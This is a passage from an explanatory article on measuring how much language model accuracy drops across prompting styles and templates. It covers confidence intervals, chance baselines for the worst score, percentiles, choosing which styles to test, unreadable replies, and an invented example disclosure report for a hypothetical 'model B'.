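| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7 (23.6 to 29.7) | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| Qwen 3 8B | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.3) |

Llama's biology result shows why a narrow interval isn't enough to explain a drop. The interval rules out chance, but 31% of Llama's chain-of-thought replies contained no readable answer, compared with 2% of its direct replies. Most of the failed replies stated that the model was ready for the question, which the prompt had already given. Among readable replies, accuracy was about 67% with chain-of-thought and 65% with direct answering. The readable replies may cover easier questions, but there is no sign here that reasoning made Llama worse at biology.

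The results also show when extra runs are worthwhile. Relative to one run, k runs multiply the width of the interval by

√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k),

where r is the share of the variance in the question-by-question differences that persists from run to run. For Gemma in mathematics, r was 0.89, and five runs narrowed the interval by only about 3%. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.02, and five runs more than halved the width. Repeated runs therefore help most when a drop is small and mostly random. For a large, stable drop, only more questions help.

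### How large a drop chance would produce

An interval for one named pair of styles doesn't allow for the evaluator having picked the lowest of many. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, deal with a similar problem in prompt optimization. Their worst case is the lowest accuracy among groups of data, such as languages, but their test carries over to styles:

1. Calculate each style's drop from the reference.
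2. Resample the questions several thousand times, using the same draw for every style, and recalculate all the drops.
3. Subtract each style's original drop from its resampled drops, which leaves only the noise.
4. In each draw, record the largest remaining drop, or zero if they are all negative.

If no style differed from the reference, the expected worst-case drop would be the average of the recorded values. The evaluator should attribute an observed drop to the styles only if it exceeds at least the 95th percentile of those values.

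This baseline can be high. On a test of toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest accuracy among eight groups by 1.9 points, but chance would have produced an average gain of 2.7 points. On all three of Marchenko and Somov's benchmarks, the best prompt's gain from chance was about three times as large for the lowest accuracy as for accuracy on the whole test.

The minimum can also understate an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, originally the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points, but the minimum rose by only 2.4 because German became the lowest. Similarly, if model B's zero-shot direct score rose from 55 to 65, few-shot direct answering, at 57, would become the worst style, and the worst-case drop would shrink by only 2 points, from 29 to 27. An evaluator who compares versions of a model should therefore keep tracking the style that was originally worst.

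### A low percentile when there are many templates

The lowest score keeps falling as an evaluator adds templates, even if the new ones are no worse than the old. If template scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest score averages 70.4% with 10 templates, 67.5% with 100, and 65.3% with 1,000. By contrast, the estimated 5th percentile settles near 70.1% and becomes more precise as templates are added.

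PromptEval's quantiles are useful for worst-case reporting. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues interpret the 5th percentile as the performance available to a user unfamiliar with prompting, and the 95th as what an expert could achieve. They find the 5th percentile by counting up from the lowest score until they have covered 5% of the templates. With 100 templates, this gives the fifth-lowest score, but with 20 or fewer it gives the lowest. A percentile is therefore no use for three or four prompting styles, but it is useful within a style, where an evaluator can write dozens of templates.

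Percentiles don't remove sampling noise. If the templates' true accuracies and the noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, and the 5th percentile lies 4.7 points below the mean instead of 3.3. PromptEval reduces this problem, though its estimates of extreme percentiles still need more data than its estimates of the median.

The worst-case drop also depends on whether the evaluator takes the minimum over the whole benchmark or within each subject. Across 100 templates, 15 open models had fairly small spreads in accuracy on MMLU as a whole, but their spreads on individual subjects averaged around 10 points. Much of that subject-level spread could be noise. A subject has about 246 questions on average, and if all 100 templates had a true accuracy of 65%, with a correlation of 0.8 between their results, chance would still produce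 a spread of about 7 points.

### Which styles belong in the set

Adding a prompting style can only lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's XSTest scores varied by 10.5 points across four conservative set-ups and by 42.8 points across all 48. A developer who tests three styles can usually report a smaller drop than one who tests ten, so drops are comparable only when they cover the same declared set of styles.

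The first rule for choosing the set of prompting styles is to include styles that people use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that tests reflect the conditions of actual use as far as practical. It also suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but doesn't specify which prompts they should cover. For a general-purpose model, both direct answering and chain-of-thought belong in the set.

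Li and colleagues sort their settings into two tiers, which is a good way to handle doubtful cases. The core tier contains settings for which they found a precedent in benchmarks or evaluation software, plus a moderate temperature. The stress tier contains chain-of-thought and a higher temperature, because they knew of no paper on these five benchmarks that used either by default. On a mathematics test, chain-of-thought would belong in the core tier. Giving a separate minimum for each tier lets readers see whether the worst result depends on an unusual setting.

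The evaluator should also fix the set before seeing any scores. Li and colleagues stored their rules in a version-controlled file with a digital fingerprint, so that later edits would be visible. They also disclosed what they decided afterwards, including the pass marks and which results to highlight. The Network describes a broader form of preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before setting up the model for testing.

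Evaluators need to count unreadable replies separately for each prompting style. If they mark these replies wrong without reporting how many there were, a formatting problem looks like a loss of ability, as it did for Llama in biology. But deleting the replies can inflate the score of a style that tends to produce them on hard questions. The safest course is to count them as wrong in the main score, report their share beside it, and calculate how much the drop would change if they had all been right.

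### Separating styles, templates and runs

A single minimum over every prompt and run mixes three kinds of variation. Suppose the evaluator tests model B with three templates in each style.

| Style | Main template | Second template | Third template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot direct | 55 | 52 | 57 |
| Few-shot direct | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 84 | 82 | 85 |

The score drops 32 points from the main chain-of-thought template to the lowest of the nine scores. Of these, 29 points are the drop between styles, measured from the chain-of-thought median to the zero-shot direct median. The other 3 points are the drop from the main zero-shot direct template to the lowest one in that style. Two runs of the main template with nothing changed differ by 2 points, so the 3-point drop could easily be run-to-run variation.

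A user who can't ask for reasoning, perhaps because replies must be fast, faces the 29-point drop. Rewording the request might recover a few points at most.

Each repeat run must get new replies from the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a gateway between the evaluator and the models was saving replies and returning them again. At first, 99.8% of the "repeated" results were identical copies, which made run-to-run variation appear to be zero. Comparing the replies' identification codes exposed the problem. Anand also audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, so readers often can't tell whether a small drop exceeds run-to-run variation.

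### A completed report for model B

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card with six fields:

- the exact setting on every dimension, such as template, number of examples and scoring rule
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of alternatives
- how often a pass or fail verdict changes, at a threshold that someone else has set
- how stable the ranking is among a declared list of models
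- what the evaluator did not vary.

They call the card a starting point and concede that a developer who chooses the set of alternatives can game it. They suggest that someone other than the party making the claim govern the card. The card also has no reference style, so it gives a range of scores but no worst-case drop.

The invented report below fills that gap for model B on a mathematics test. Items marked "Card" come from Li and colleagues' proposal, and those marked "Guidance" are based on documents from the Network or NIST. Items marked "Synthesis" combine findings from several studies and come from neither the card nor the guidance.

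| Item | Model B | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Three styles with three templates each, fixed before the test and published in full | Card, guidance |
| Questions | The same 500 for every prompt; results apply to these questions only | Guidance |
| Runs | Two per main template, 2 points apart, with no saved replies | Guidance |
| Scoring rule | Number after "Answer:"; unreadable replies count as wrong | Card, guidance |
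| Unreadable replies | 2% zero-shot direct, 0% few-shot direct, 1% chain-of-thought | Synthesis |
| Score per style | 55% zero-shot direct, 57% few-shot direct, 84% chain-of-thought | Card |
| Reference style | Zero-shot chain-of-thought, because the developer recommends it | Synthesis |
| Worst-case drop | 29 points, to zero-shot direct (95% interval 24 to 34) | Synthesis; interval from guidance |
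| Split-sample check | Both halves pick zero-shot direct, with drops of 28 and 30 points | Synthesis |
| Drop expected by chance | About 1.5 points | Synthesis |
| One-sided counts, first run | 170 questions right only with chain-of-thought, 25 only with zero-shot direct | Synthesis |
| How the direct answer was obtained | Requested with "Give only the final answer"; 4% of replies exceed 16 tokens; forced answers score 53% | Ariel and colleagues |
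| Largest difference between templates | 5 points zero-shot direct, 4 few-shot direct, 3 chain-of-thought | Synthesis |
| Pass mark of 60%, set by the buyer | Passes only with chain-of-thought | Card |
| Ranking against model A | Ahead with chain-of-thought, behind with both direct styles | Card |
| Not varied | Temperature, system message, worked examples, language; no few-shot chain-of-thought | Card |

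The interval comes from the one-sided counts, g = 170 and l = 25. With N = 500, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of the 29-point drop. It is slightly wider than necessary because it uses only one of the two runs. Formatting can't explain much of the drop, which would still be 27 points if every unreadable direct reply had been right.
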